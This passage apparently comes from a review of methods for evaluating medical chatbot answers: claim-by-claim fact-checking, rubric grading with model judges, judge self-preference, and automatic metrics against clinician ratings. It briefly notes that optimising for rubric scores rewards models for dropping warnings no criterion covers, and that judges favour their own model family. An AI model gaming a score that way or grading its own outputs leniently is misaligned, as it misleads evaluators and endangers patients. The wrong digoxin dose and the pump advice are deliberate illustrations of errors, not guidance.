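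For each statement, VeriFact retrieves up to 50 facts from the patient's other notes. The verifier then labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". Three of 25 clinicians also labelled each statement independently, which took 1,618 hours in total. The majority label counted as correct, and further clinicians settled the cases where all three gave different labels.

| Summaries written by the model | VeriFact's best agreement with the final labels | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
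|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

On single claims, VeriFact and the clinicians are practically level. Chung and colleagues' abstract suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on single claims. The paper in the journal *NEJM AI* raises VeriFact's figure to 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), and still compares it with 88.5%.

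The comparison also favored VeriFact. The study compared VeriFact's labels with the clinicians' majority label, in which individual slips tend to cancel out, but it compared each clinician with individual colleagues. Comparing each clinician with a consensus of the others would be fairer. VeriFact's result is still impressive for a system that runs on an openly available model from 2024.

Most of the statements were supported, so overall agreement is a poor measure of how well the system finds errors. When at least one clinician labeled a single claim in the model-written summaries "Not Supported", the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Selecting claims this way guarantees a low figure, as with the rare harm flags in clinicians' ratings. Even so, the labels are least certain for the statements that a fact-check is supposed to find.

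VeriFact's agreement with the final labels rose from 70.9% to 88.8% when it retrieved 50 facts per claim instead of five, with the other settings unchanged. Many of the apparent hallucinations with only five facts were therefore failures to find the right note.

The order of the evidence can also change the verifier's verdict. According to one summary, a patient was confused because he had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. His record mentioned the mix-up, but his doctors had attributed the confusion to an infection. The verifier rejected the summary's claim when the seven retrieved facts were in order of relevance and accepted it when the same facts were in order of date. Evaluators can test for this by shuffling the evidence and counting how many verdicts change.

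On the doctors' own summaries, agreement fell to about 65% for single claims. It rose to 79% when "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" counted as one label. The doctors had used bedside conversations and notes from other wards, which weren't in the dataset, so many correct statements had no support in the available record. A real record may also contain a wrong diagnosis copied from note to note, and VeriFact will pass a summary that repeats it.

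### Checking for additions and omissions

When a model edits an existing text, the original supplies a ready-made list of required facts. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, used this in a test called MedFactChecking. They collected 163 messages from men who had had prostate surgery, along with their doctors' replies, and asked language models to make the replies more empathetic. They then checked the facts in both directions:

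Fact-Recall = facts from the original that the edited reply still supports / all facts in the original

Fact-Precision = facts in the edited reply that the original supports / all facts in the edited reply

Suppose a doctor's reply contains four facts, and the edited version keeps three of them and adds two. Fact-Recall is 3/4 = 75% and Fact-Precision is 3/5 = 60%. The missing fact might be the instruction to call if a fever develops, and one addition might be an unfounded promise that the cancer won't return. The prompt used to split replies into facts excludes expressions of sympathy, so warmer wording doesn't lower either score.

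Doctors' replies vary in length, so the recall score depends on how it is averaged. If a two-fact reply loses one fact and an 18-fact reply loses none, the average of the two recall scores is 75%. Pooling the facts gives 19/20, or 95%. Luo and colleagues report both averages. For safety, the average per reply is usually more informative, because the patient who got the short reply lost half of the doctor's advice.

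These scores treat the doctor's reply as correct, so both fall if it contains a wrong dose and the model corrects it.

A new answer or summary has no original to compare it with, so experts must list the facts it should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians defined the key facts for a summary of a hospital stay, and several language models voted on whether the summary included each one. The models' majority vote agreed closely with the verdict of seven physicians (kappa 0.81). This may be partly because checking whether a summary contains a given fact is easier than judging whether a medical claim is true. Like yes/no criteria, this method doesn't detect the omission of facts that the clinicians didn't think to list.

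Jung and colleagues took their required facts from the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which gave them lists for more than 9,000 questions without new work by experts. They blocked the AI systems from opening the reviews. The best of the eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of only 0.337. A true statement counts as unsupported if the review doesn't mention it, so this score doesn't mean that two-thirds of the system's claims were false. Low recall also lowers F1, so the answers may have left out much of what the reviewers considered important.

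### Do the cited sources support the answer?

When a medical chatbot cites references, evaluators can also check whether each source supports the claim it is attached to. The verifier reads only the cited source, not the best source available. A true claim can fail this check, for example if the cited paper studied a different drug. Evaluators should report both the share of citations that support their claims and the share of claims with at least one supporting citation. A model that makes ten claims and provides one citation, which supports its claim, would score 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second.

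The verifier should have the full text of the source where possible, because an abstract may leave out the dose or the patients excluded from a trial. It should also record citations to nonexistent papers separately from citations to real papers that don't support the claim. A reader can discover a fake reference with a quick search, but has to read a real paper to find that it doesn't support the claim.

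Checking that an answer's references are reputable isn't enough, because a model can find the right source and still answer poorly. Jung and colleagues also tested public products, including Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, without blocking the Cochrane reviews. The products' F1 scores ranged from 0.361 to 0.522, and some answers contradicted the reviews. These scores compare whole answers with the reviews and don't measure whether each citation supports its claim.

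### Outdated sources and shared mistakes

If the search finds only American guidance from 2015, the verifier will accept the outdated claim about azithromycin. If the search also finds the 2021 guidance, the passages conflict, and a majority vote could favour the older advice because more pages repeat it. Evaluators should record the date and country of each source, give current guidelines priority and allow "sources conflict" as a verdict.

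The evidence can't always settle whether a claim is true. Iqbal and colleagues excluded 423 of the 750 expert-labelled consumer-health claims in HealthFC because the evidence was insufficient. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2026), clinical experts had trouble connecting real claims from social media with clinical trials. The claims were often too vague, and the verdicts were partly subjective. For example, "Vitamin D helps with depression" could be about people with a deficiency or about everyone, and the verdict may depend on which the checker assumes. Labelling such claims only "true" or "false" makes the score look more certain than it is.

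The verifier may also share the answering model's mistakes. Models learn from much of the same text, so both may have learned the old advice about azithromycin. The risk is greatest when the verifier judges claims without outside evidence, as GPT-4o did in one of Huang and colleagues' tests. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* considers a similar case, in which a patient at home asks a chatbot to check its own earlier answer.

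Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false. A verifier that catches 90% of these would miss false claims amounting to 0.5% of all claims. But if the verifier makes the same mistake as the model on half of the false claims and catches 90% of the rest, it would miss 2.5% + 0.25% = 2.75%, more than five times as many. Using a verifier from another developer may help, but checking claims against outside evidence and testing the verifier on known false claims are better safeguards. The test claims should include plausible but outdated advice, since a verifier that rejects absurd claims may still accept outdated ones.

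Some systems also fact-check an answer before showing it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one that splits its draft into claims, rewrites those that the retrieved text doesn't support, and repeats this up to three times. This could make answers safer, but evaluators shouldn't grade the system with the same verifier and sources. The system has already removed the errors that this verifier can detect, so the remaining errors are mostly ones it would miss again.

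### Two dangerous answers with high scores

Suppose a woman with atrial fibrillation asks how to take digoxin, a drug that slows the heart. The answer makes 20 claims, and 19 are correct. The other gives her daily dose as 1.25 mg instead of 0.125 mg. Precision is 19/20 = 95%, but following the answer could cause a fatal heart rhythm. The verifier might even miss the error and score the answer 100%. Some sources give a total of around 1 mg, in divided doses, for the first day of treatment, and the verifier could mistake this starting dose for a daily one.

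Suppose a man asks about back pain and mentions that he is numb between the legs and can't pass urine. The answer makes five claims: most back pain improves within weeks, staying active helps, heat can ease the pain, ibuprofen can relieve it, and ibuprofen can irritate the stomach. All five are true as general statements, so precision is 100%. But the answer doesn't tell him to go to an emergency department immediately. His symptoms suggest that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine, and a delay could leave him permanently incontinent.

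Recall reveals the problem with the second answer if the list of required facts is good. Suppose the list contains the emergency referral, the likely cause, the danger of delay and a way to relieve pain. The answer covers only pain relief, so recall is 25% and F1 is 0.40. Recall is much less useful for the digoxin answer. If that answer covers four of five required facts and gets only the dose wrong, recall is 80% and F1 is still 0.87.

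One remedy is to weight claims by their possible consequences:

weighted precision = total weight of supported claims / total weight of all claims

If the digoxin dose has a weight of 20 and every other claim has a weight of 1, weighted precision is 19/39, or 49%. With a weight of 5 for the dose, it is 19/24, or 79%. The result depends heavily on a weight that nobody can measure exactly, so clinicians should choose the weights before they see the answers. The answer for the man with back pain still has a weighted precision of 100%, because the missing referral isn't one of its claims. The required facts therefore need weights too. If the referral has a weight of 20 and the other three facts have a weight of 1, the answer's recall falls from 25% to 1/23, or about 4%.

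Even with weighting, adding true claims to an answer reduces a dangerous error's effect on the score. If the digoxin answer also contained 20 harmless true claims, its ordinary precision would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and its weighted precision, with a weight of 20 for the dose, would rise from 49% to 66%, but the woman would be in just as much danger. Evaluators should report the number of answers with a potentially serious error or omission alongside the average score. A clinician should read every unsupported claim about a drug, a dose or the urgency of care, as well as a sample of the claims the verifier accepted.

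## Grading with rubrics and model judges

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking answers to one case. Like the list of required facts in a claim-by-claim check, it can reveal what an answer leaves out. Its criteria can also add points for asking a good question and subtract points for dangerous advice. A model judge marks the answer against each criterion, so once doctors have written the rubric, evaluators can grade thousands of answers without the doctors' help. The score depends on whether the doctors thought of the right criteria and whether the judge applies them as a doctor would.

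### From criteria to a score

Suppose a doctor writes this rubric for the man with the insulin pump:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends a urine test for chlamydia and gonorrhoea | 10 |
| Says that his girlfriend needs treatment | 5 |
| Asks about drug allergies | 5 |
| Recommends ciprofloxacin | −8 |

The doctor words each criterion so that the judge can answer yes or no, and gives more points to what matters more. The judge receives the man's question, the model's answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets it. "Meeting" the last criterion means making the mistake. The score is

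score = total points of the criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose an answer recommends the urine test, mentions the girlfriend, and suggests ciprofloxacin while the man waits for his results. It scores (10 + 5 − 8)/20 = 7/20, or 35%. An answer that only recommended ciprofloxacin would score −8/20, or −40%.

Points earned on other criteria can offset a dangerous mistake. If the first answer also asked about allergies, it would score 12/20, or 60%. An answer that only recommended the urine test would score 50%. Ranking by score would put the answer with the wrong antibiotic first, so evaluators should also report how many answers incurred a serious penalty.

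A false statement doesn't lower the score if no criterion covers it. Suppose the 35% answer also included advice to switch off the man's insulin pump until the infection clears, which could kill someone with type 1 diabetes. No criterion covers the pump, so the score would still be 35%. An answer that met all three positive criteria and avoided ciprofloxacin would score 100% even with that advice in it.

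### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's HealthBench made this method common in 2025. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as over 5,000 health conversations from 262 physicians in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. In one conversation about starting insulin, included in the UK AI Security Institute's guide to running HealthBench, a reply earns 5 points for explaining why the patient needs it. The usual judge is GPT-4.1. Physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met a HealthBench criterion, so no judge could match all of them.

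HealthBench is losing its value for comparing models. *InclusionMed* tested eight current models on it, from small to flagship, and left the benchmark out of its index because the models' scores were too close together (a standard deviation of 4 points or less).

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, contains 525 conversations in which a physician asks for advice on a patient, help with a document, or a summary of medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric. The rubrics average 2.2 criteria per case, compared with 11.5 in the HealthBench sample that Farrow and colleagues used.

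OpenAI chose the cases from 15,079 candidates, partly for their difficulty. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who introduced the test, report that conversations that were difficult for OpenAI's own recent models are about 3.5 times as common in the test as among the candidates. In about a third of the cases, physicians were trying to make the model fail. The scores therefore don't show how often models succeed in ordinary use.

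The judge is GPT-5.4. Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so each answer loses 1.47 points (out of 100) for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A 4,000-character answer loses about 5.9 points.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch:

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
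| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians answered cases in their own specialty, with web access and no time limit. A doctor replying to a colleague may lose credit for leaving out points that both of them take for granted, so the physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean that most of their advice was wrong. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test, physicians' own answers similarly met only 34% of the criteria that other physicians had written.

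The 59.0 isn't an accuracy rate either. OpenAI says that doctors who tried ChatGPT for Clinicians before launch rated 99.6% of the responses in 6,924 conversations as safe and accurate. Both figures could be right, because the test consists largely of hard cases and its rubrics reward completeness as well as accuracy.

Newer models score higher. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* published results for current models, using the same judge and length adjustment and running each case eight times. It reports scores by type of task, with no overall figure for each model. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 on each of the five types of task that make up the test, so its overall score must be above 61. A second breakdown, by type of expertise, implies that its overall score is no higher than about 65. GPT-6 Astra, without the clinical tools in ChatGPT for Clinicians, has therefore overtaken that product's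 launch score.

The breakdown is more useful for judging safety than an overall score. Among the ten leading models in the index, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 59.1 for assessment and diagnosis, and 53.0 for planning and carrying out treatment. On cases about safety and ethics, the median was only 48.8, and individual models scored from 21.0 to 62.5. A hospital that chose a model by its overall score could miss a large weakness in the cases where a bad answer does the most harm.

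The test set-up also affects scores. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested a system that their company, TietAI, had built from several Google Gemini models. In 115 of the 525 cases, the physician asks a follow-up question, such as one requesting a table of foods allowed on a diet mentioned earlier. When the test program passed on only the last message, it left out which diet the physician meant. Passing on the whole conversation, with no change to the system itself, raised the score from 52.2 to 58.5 with GPT-5 as the judge. That increase is larger than the gap between most of the models at launch.

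A later version of MDIA scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco present as 3.7 points better than ChatGPT for Clinicians. The standard error of MDIA's score is about 2.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The scoring formula in their paper also has no length adjustment, and it is unclear whether OpenAI passed on whole conversations.

### When a developer builds the test

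OpenAI designed HealthBench Professional, chose its cases, supplied the judge, and released the winning product at the same time as the benchmark. It therefore had many chances to influence the ranking, even unintentionally, though this doesn't make the result false.

Picking cases that OpenAI's models found difficult probably lowered their scores compared with those of other companies' models. Other choices may have helped OpenAI's models. The conversations took place in ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the tasks are ones that physicians already brought to that product, and GPT-5.4 graded its own answers. OpenAI has also published the cases, which lets outsiders check the results but means future models may be trained on the rubrics.

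*InclusionMed*'s rerun placed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in the top two in all six medical specialties it reports. That supports OpenAI's strong showing, but the judge was again GPT-5.4, so the result could still reflect a preference for OpenAI's models. On PhysicianBench, where models carry out tasks in simulated patient records and programs check part of the work, GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%. PhysicianBench tests different skills, so Claude's lead there doesn't prove that the GPT-5.4 judge was biased. A better check would be for judge models from other developers to regrade the same HealthBench Professional answers, and for outside doctors to grade a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer.

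### Errors that rubrics miss

Farrow and colleagues measured how often a rubric score stays the same when an answer gets worse. They had OpenAI's o3 model answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. A second model, which never saw the rubric, then made altered copies of each answer, adding one error to each and leaving the rest almost unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and missed contraindications (reasons why a patient should not have a treatment). A program checked that each edit was small, and a model judge checked that the error was present and could affect care. Each benchmark's usual judge then graded the original and altered answers with the same rubric.

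| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (1,921 pairs) | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench (2,700 pairs) | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional (1,723 pairs) | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The first column probably overstates how many errors the rubrics caught, because the judge graded the two versions separately and its verdicts on borderline criteria can vary by chance. If chance favoured each version equally often, the HealthBench rubrics detected only about 20% of the errors (31.1 − 11.2). HealthBench Professional did worst, probably because two criteria per case leave most of an answer unchecked.

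Most of the planted errors were serious. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors and the rest medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they said that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Some of the errors that worried them most were among those that the rubrics were worst at detecting:

| Planted error in HealthBench answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Reviews saying it could change care |
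|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 73% | 24% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 61% | 34% | 94% |
| Missed contraindication | 57% | 39% | 94% |
| Omission of an important step | 34% | 56% | 94% |
| Wrong dose | 20% | 69% | 100% |
| Wrong threshold for acting | 16% | 72% | 100% |

Rubric writers can predict that an answer about chest pain should send the patient to hospital, so they write a criterion for it, but they can't predict every number that a model might get wrong. In more than half of the pairs, the rubric evidently didn't include the missing step, which is surprising because rubrics are supposed to be good at finding omissions.

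A general criterion, such as "contains no medical errors", would cover the advice about the insulin pump, but the judge would need enough medical knowledge to recognise the error. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues compared rubrics on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to medical research questions. With a general rubric, GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer a higher score in 71% of pairs, but the smaller Qwen3-14B did so in only 47%. With rubrics that named the relevant facts for each question, the figures rose to 79% for GPT-4.1 and 75% for Qwen3-14B. Specific criteria supply much of the knowledge that a weak judge lacks. The model that wrote these rubrics had seen the research behind the correct answers, so rubrics written without that research would probably do less well.

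The team also tried fact-checking on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored equally. The method split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it found about 78% of the errors the rubric had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may have been right. A flag therefore gives a clinician reason to check a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is wrong.

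This experiment included only pairs on which the rubric had failed, and it left out omissions, which a claim check can't find, so it doesn't show that fact-checking is better than rubrics overall. The two methods work best together, because a rubric checks whether the answer contains what it should and a claim check tests everything the answer says. Developers also use rubric scores to train models, which is another reason to combine the methods, since rubric scores alone don't penalize errors that no criterion covers.

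### Do judges mark as doctors do?

A model judge can misapply a good rubric and give wrong scores. To check for this, evaluators have doctors grade a sample of the same answers, then measure how closely the judge agrees with the doctors.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compares both model judges and individual human raters with a human majority, an unusually fair test that the VeriFact study lacked. Five models filled in the missing words on 3,800 flashcards for German medical students, and nine models judged the answers. Ten raters from the study's panel of physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. Agreement between each rater and the majority of the other nine averaged a kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 when compared with the majority of all ten.

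The other eight judges had kappas between 0.33 and 0.62, so the result for Gemini 3 Flash doesn't apply to model judges in general. The answers were also short, and the doctors could see the flashcard's own answer, which made the task easier than judging a page of advice without a reference.

The study let raters abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The median doctor abstained on 13.7% of answers to the hardest questions, but the model judge Gemini 3 Flash never abstained on any question. Evaluators therefore can't tell from its marks which answers a specialist should check.

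Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba validated judges on longer answers. Each of the 2,500 cases in their test has 30 one-point criteria. Two groups of physicians each marked 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" decisions.

| Comparison | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One group of physicians with the other | 0.772 |
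| GPT-5.1 with the physicians | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B with the physicians | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' marks, with the physicians | 0.826 |

The trained judge seems to agree with physicians more than physicians agree with one another. But it appears to have been trained on answers to the same 250 cases used to test it, although different models wrote the training answers. If so, it had learned how physicians apply those criteria before the test, and it would probably do less well on new criteria.

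GPT-5.1, the main judge, was much stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This matters because the main score has a threshold based on physicians' work. Their own answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average, so an answer that meets s criteria scores

max(0, s − 9) / 21

Meeting nine criteria earns a score of zero, meeting 10 earns 4.8% and meeting 20 earns 52%. GPT-5.2 came first with 32.9%, although it met 52.1% of all criteria. The threshold prevents a model from scoring well by collecting a few easy points in every case. But physicians graded the answers used to set the threshold, while GPT-5.1, a stricter grader, graded the models' answers, so a model had to answer better than the physicians did to reach it.

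The test also has no penalties, and an answer that omits an emergency warning forgoes the same single point as one that omits a minor courtesy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't replace a full safety audit.

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge only for what the judge could check against a list. The study found that models give less information to people who write in a less educated way. The researchers wrote 4,320 versions of 60 low-risk questions in English and Chinese, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers from 1 to 5, using a checklist for each question to grade completeness and practical usefulness.

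Human raters graded 230 of the answers that the model judge graded. Weighted kappa between the judge and the humans was 0.82 for completeness, 0.79 for oversimplification and 0.77 for practical usefulness. They gave the same grade 73–83% of the time and almost never differed by more than one grade. They agreed perfectly on whether answers dodged the question or contained too many disclaimers, but this is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because nearly every answer got the same grade on both.

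Xu and colleagues had two medically trained raters assess factual accuracy because it requires specialist knowledge. The kappas of 0.77–0.82 are therefore no evidence that the model judge can recognise a false statement. The raters found no factual errors in the 230 answers. By the rule of three, the true rate of answers with errors could still be about 1.3%, and it could be higher for riskier questions.

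### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may be more lenient when it grades answers from its own model or from others by the same developer. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's marks for its own answers with marks from judges in other model families. Four of the five models that judged themselves accepted more of their own answers than the other judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, accepted fewer, by 4.4 points. In five of six comparisons, judges were also more lenient with another model from the same developer, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

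Some of this may be general leniency. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of all answers, whoever wrote them, and other judges accept 50%. By this method, the judge would appear to favour its own answers by 10 points. Evaluators should subtract the gap between that judge and the others on answers from other model families, because only the remainder is evidence of favouritism. The MDIA scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that Gemini-based system 65.9, three points more than GPT-5.4 did, but it might have given every system three points more.

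Like the verifier in a claim check, a judge may share the answering model's mistakes, such as the outdated advice on azithromycin. This is less likely when the criterion names the current first-choice treatment.

Xu and colleagues instead checked whether their OpenAI judge agreed with the human raters equally well on each model's answers. They found no sign that it favoured GPT-5.4, but with 230 answers spread over five models, they could easily have missed a small preference.

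The simplest remedy is a judge from a model family that isn't being tested, but this is difficult when a test covers every major developer. MedHELM uses a jury of several models instead. A jury can reduce the effect of one model's bias towards its own family, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than a single judge. In the German study, the best five-model jury had a kappa of 0.695, practically the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone. Evaluators who use a jury should publish each judge's scores separately, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the judge.

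### Length and the cost of a warning

Model judges already give long answers an advantage, and rubrics add to it because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. If the rubric has few penalties, a model loses few points by listing as many tests and treatments as possible, including ones the patient shouldn't have.

The length adjustment in HealthBench Professional reduces this advantage, but it applies regardless of what the text says. Suppose an answer is already over 2,000 characters long and the model adds a 200-character warning not to switch off the insulin pump. The added length lowers the score by about 0.6 points out of 100. If a criterion worth 5 of the rubric's 20 points covers the warning, the answer also gains 25 points. If no criterion covers it, the answer gains nothing. Training a model to maximise this score therefore encourages it to leave out warnings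 that the rubric doesn't cover.

Evaluators should publish scores with and without the adjustment for length, along with the typical length of each model's answers. They can also ask a model for a short and a long version of the same answer and have a clinician review what the short one leaves out. The rubric needs more penalties if the long version scores higher only because it repeats itself or lists unnecessary tests. If the short version omits a warning the patient needs, evaluators should add a criterion for that warning.

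## Checking automatic scores against clinicians

The only way to find out whether a metric or model judge works is to run it on answers that clinicians have also graded. Published comparisons reach very different conclusions about the same metrics, largely because they use different answers and measure agreement differently.

### How to test a metric

Evaluators should start by collecting answers from both strong and weak models to the kind of question they care about. Several clinicians grade every answer independently, without seeing any automatic scores. The evaluators then score the same answers with each candidate method. ROUGE is worth including because an automatic judge that costs hundreds of dollars to run should do better than a free count of the words an answer shares with a reference answer.

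The next step is to compare each method's scores with the clinicians' scores, and the clinicians' scores with one another. Correlation is enough if the scores will only rank models, but not if there is a pass mark, because a judge that scores every answer one point higher than the clinicians do still correlates perfectly with them.

Dangerous errors need a separate check. Suppose clinicians rank 100 answers and put the two dangerous ones last. A metric that puts those two first but ranks the other 98 in the same order as the clinicians still has a rank correlation of 0.88 with them. Evaluators should also report *sensitivity*, the share of harmful answers that the method flags, and *specificity*, the share of safe answers that it passes. Because harmful answers are rare, evaluators may have to add some deliberately, and should then report the results for added and natural errors separately.

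### MedHELM's 56 answers

MedHELM is a suite of 37 tests of medical work, from planning treatment to assigning billing codes. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare nine models from 2024 and early 2025. Thirteen of the tests require free-text answers. Each model in a jury of three (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) grades these answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and an answer's score is the mean of its nine marks.

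To validate the jury, 20 clinicians graded 31 clinical notes and 25 replies to patients' questions on the same three qualities. At least two clinicians graded each answer. The table shows each method's agreement with the clinicians' average, and the average agreement between pairs of clinicians. The breakdown by task and the 95% intervals come from the preprint by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025).

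| ICC (95% interval) | All 56 answers | Clinical notes | Patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model jury | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.31 (0–0.67) | 0.63 (0.15–0.83) |
| BERTScore | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.25 (0–0.64) | 0.67 (0.25–0.85) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.45 (0–0.73) | 0.34 (0–0.71) |
| Pairs of clinicians | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) | 0.46 (0.20–0.95) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |

The data are too thin to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agree with one another, and so makes it possible to grade free text without much of their time. The jury leads BERTScore by 0.03, and both intervals are about 0.6 wide. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference when two methods score the same answers. The proper check is to resample the answers and recalculate the difference each time, but it would be very unlikely to confirm a lead of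 0.03. ROUGE-L did best on the notes and BERTScore did best on the patients' questions, so the jury came first on neither task.

The form of ICC makes the agreement look stronger than it is. The team standardised each rater's scores, which removes differences in strictness, and then treated the jury and the clinicians' mean as two raters:

ICC(3,k) = (MS between answers − residual MS) / MS between answers, with k = 2

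MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation. The formula gives the reliability of the *average* of the two raters. If both sets of scores have the same spread and an ordinary correlation of r, it equals 2r/(1 + r), so an ICC of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31. The corresponding correlations are 0.28 for BERTScore, 0.22 for ROUGE-L and 0.27 for pairs of clinicians. The correlation is the relevant figure for anyone who uses the jury in place of clinicians, because they will have only the jury's score. The paper describes the coefficient as measuring absolute agreement, but because the scores are standardised, a jury that always scored one point too high would get the same coefficient as one that didn't.

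As in the VeriFact study, the comparison with clinicians favours the automatic method, because the team compared the jury with the mean of at least two clinicians but compared clinicians with one another in pairs. If two clinicians' scores have a correlation of r, the expected correlation between one clinician and the mean of two others is

r√2 / √(1 + r)

With r = 0.27, that gives 0.34, slightly above the jury's 0.31, so a fair comparison would probably have put the typical clinician level with the jury or a little ahead. The baseline is also unreliable because the team included pairs of clinicians who had as few as two answers in common.

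Even in a fair comparison, matching the clinicians would prove little, because they agreed so weakly with each other. BERTScore also reached their level, with 0.44 against the clinicians' 0.43, although its score hardly changes when someone reverses the meaning of a report. A method can match inconsistent raters by picking up something obvious that they all reward, such as whether an answer looks complete. The marks also combined accuracy with completeness and clarity, so the ICC doesn't show whether the jury detected dangerous errors.

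Bedi and colleagues also tried other combinations of three judges, and the scores of different juries correlated above 0.85 on average. This shows that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of judges. The juries could still be wrong, though, since models that share a mistake will also agree.

### Radiologists' error counts

Counts of specific errors are a clearer standard than overall ratings. For *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists marked the errors in 624 model-written chest X-ray reports, three for each of 208 reference reports, and classified each error as clinically significant or not. The team then compared the counts with the scores from nine metrics.

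Their measure was Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of reports. It is 1 if the report with the higher score always has more errors, −1 if it always has fewer, and 0 if there is no relation. A good metric should therefore have a strongly negative tau. The table gives the results for seven of the nine metrics:

| Metric | What it compares | Tau with significant errors (95% interval) |
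|---|---|---|
| GREEN | Clinical errors found by a language model | −0.18 (−0.25 to −0.12) |
| SRR-BERT | 55 diagnostic labels | −0.13 (−0.19 to −0.07) |
| ROUGE | Words | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.02) |
| BERTScore | Word vectors | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) |
| RadGraph-F1 | Findings and body parts | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
| BLEU | Runs of words | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| CheXbert | 14 disease labels | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.14) |

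ROUGE, BERTScore, RadGraph-F1 and BLEU had no clear relation to the number of significant errors. Reports with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more errors, when they should have had fewer. GREEN did best, but its correlation with errors was still weak. Its tau of −0.18 means that, ignoring ties, it put about 59% of pairs of reports in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

Some metrics did better when the team compared only the three reports on the same X-ray. BERTScore then had a tau of −0.16 and BLEU −0.15, not far behind GREEN's −0.20, although the BLEU result is based on only 89 of the 208 cases. This is probably because cases differ in ways that affect both the score and the error count. A normal X-ray, for example, may need only a few stock phrases and leave little room for mistakes. BERTScore may therefore be somewhat useful for comparing models on the same cases, but it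 is a poor way to find the worst reports in a set covering different X-rays.

CheXbert's result also depends on the kind of error. For omitted findings, its tau was −0.50, close to the −0.51 of SRR-BERT, the best metric. This makes sense because CheXbert checks whether the diseases in the reference report also appear in the new one. But no metric had a clear relation to invented findings, wrong locations or wrong severity. The best values were −0.08, −0.07 and −0.03, and all three intervals included zero. Evaluators therefore need the results for each kind of error, because the totals alone would lead them to discard CheXbert, and the omission result alone might lead them to rely on it for other errors, such as a collapsed lung reported on the wrong side.

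### A study where word overlap did better

BLEU and ROUGE-L look more useful in a study of dental scans. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that drafts reports on three-dimensional X-ray scans of the teeth, jaws and sinuses. The table shows the metrics' Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. Negative values are again good, because low numbers mean fewer errors or a better rating.

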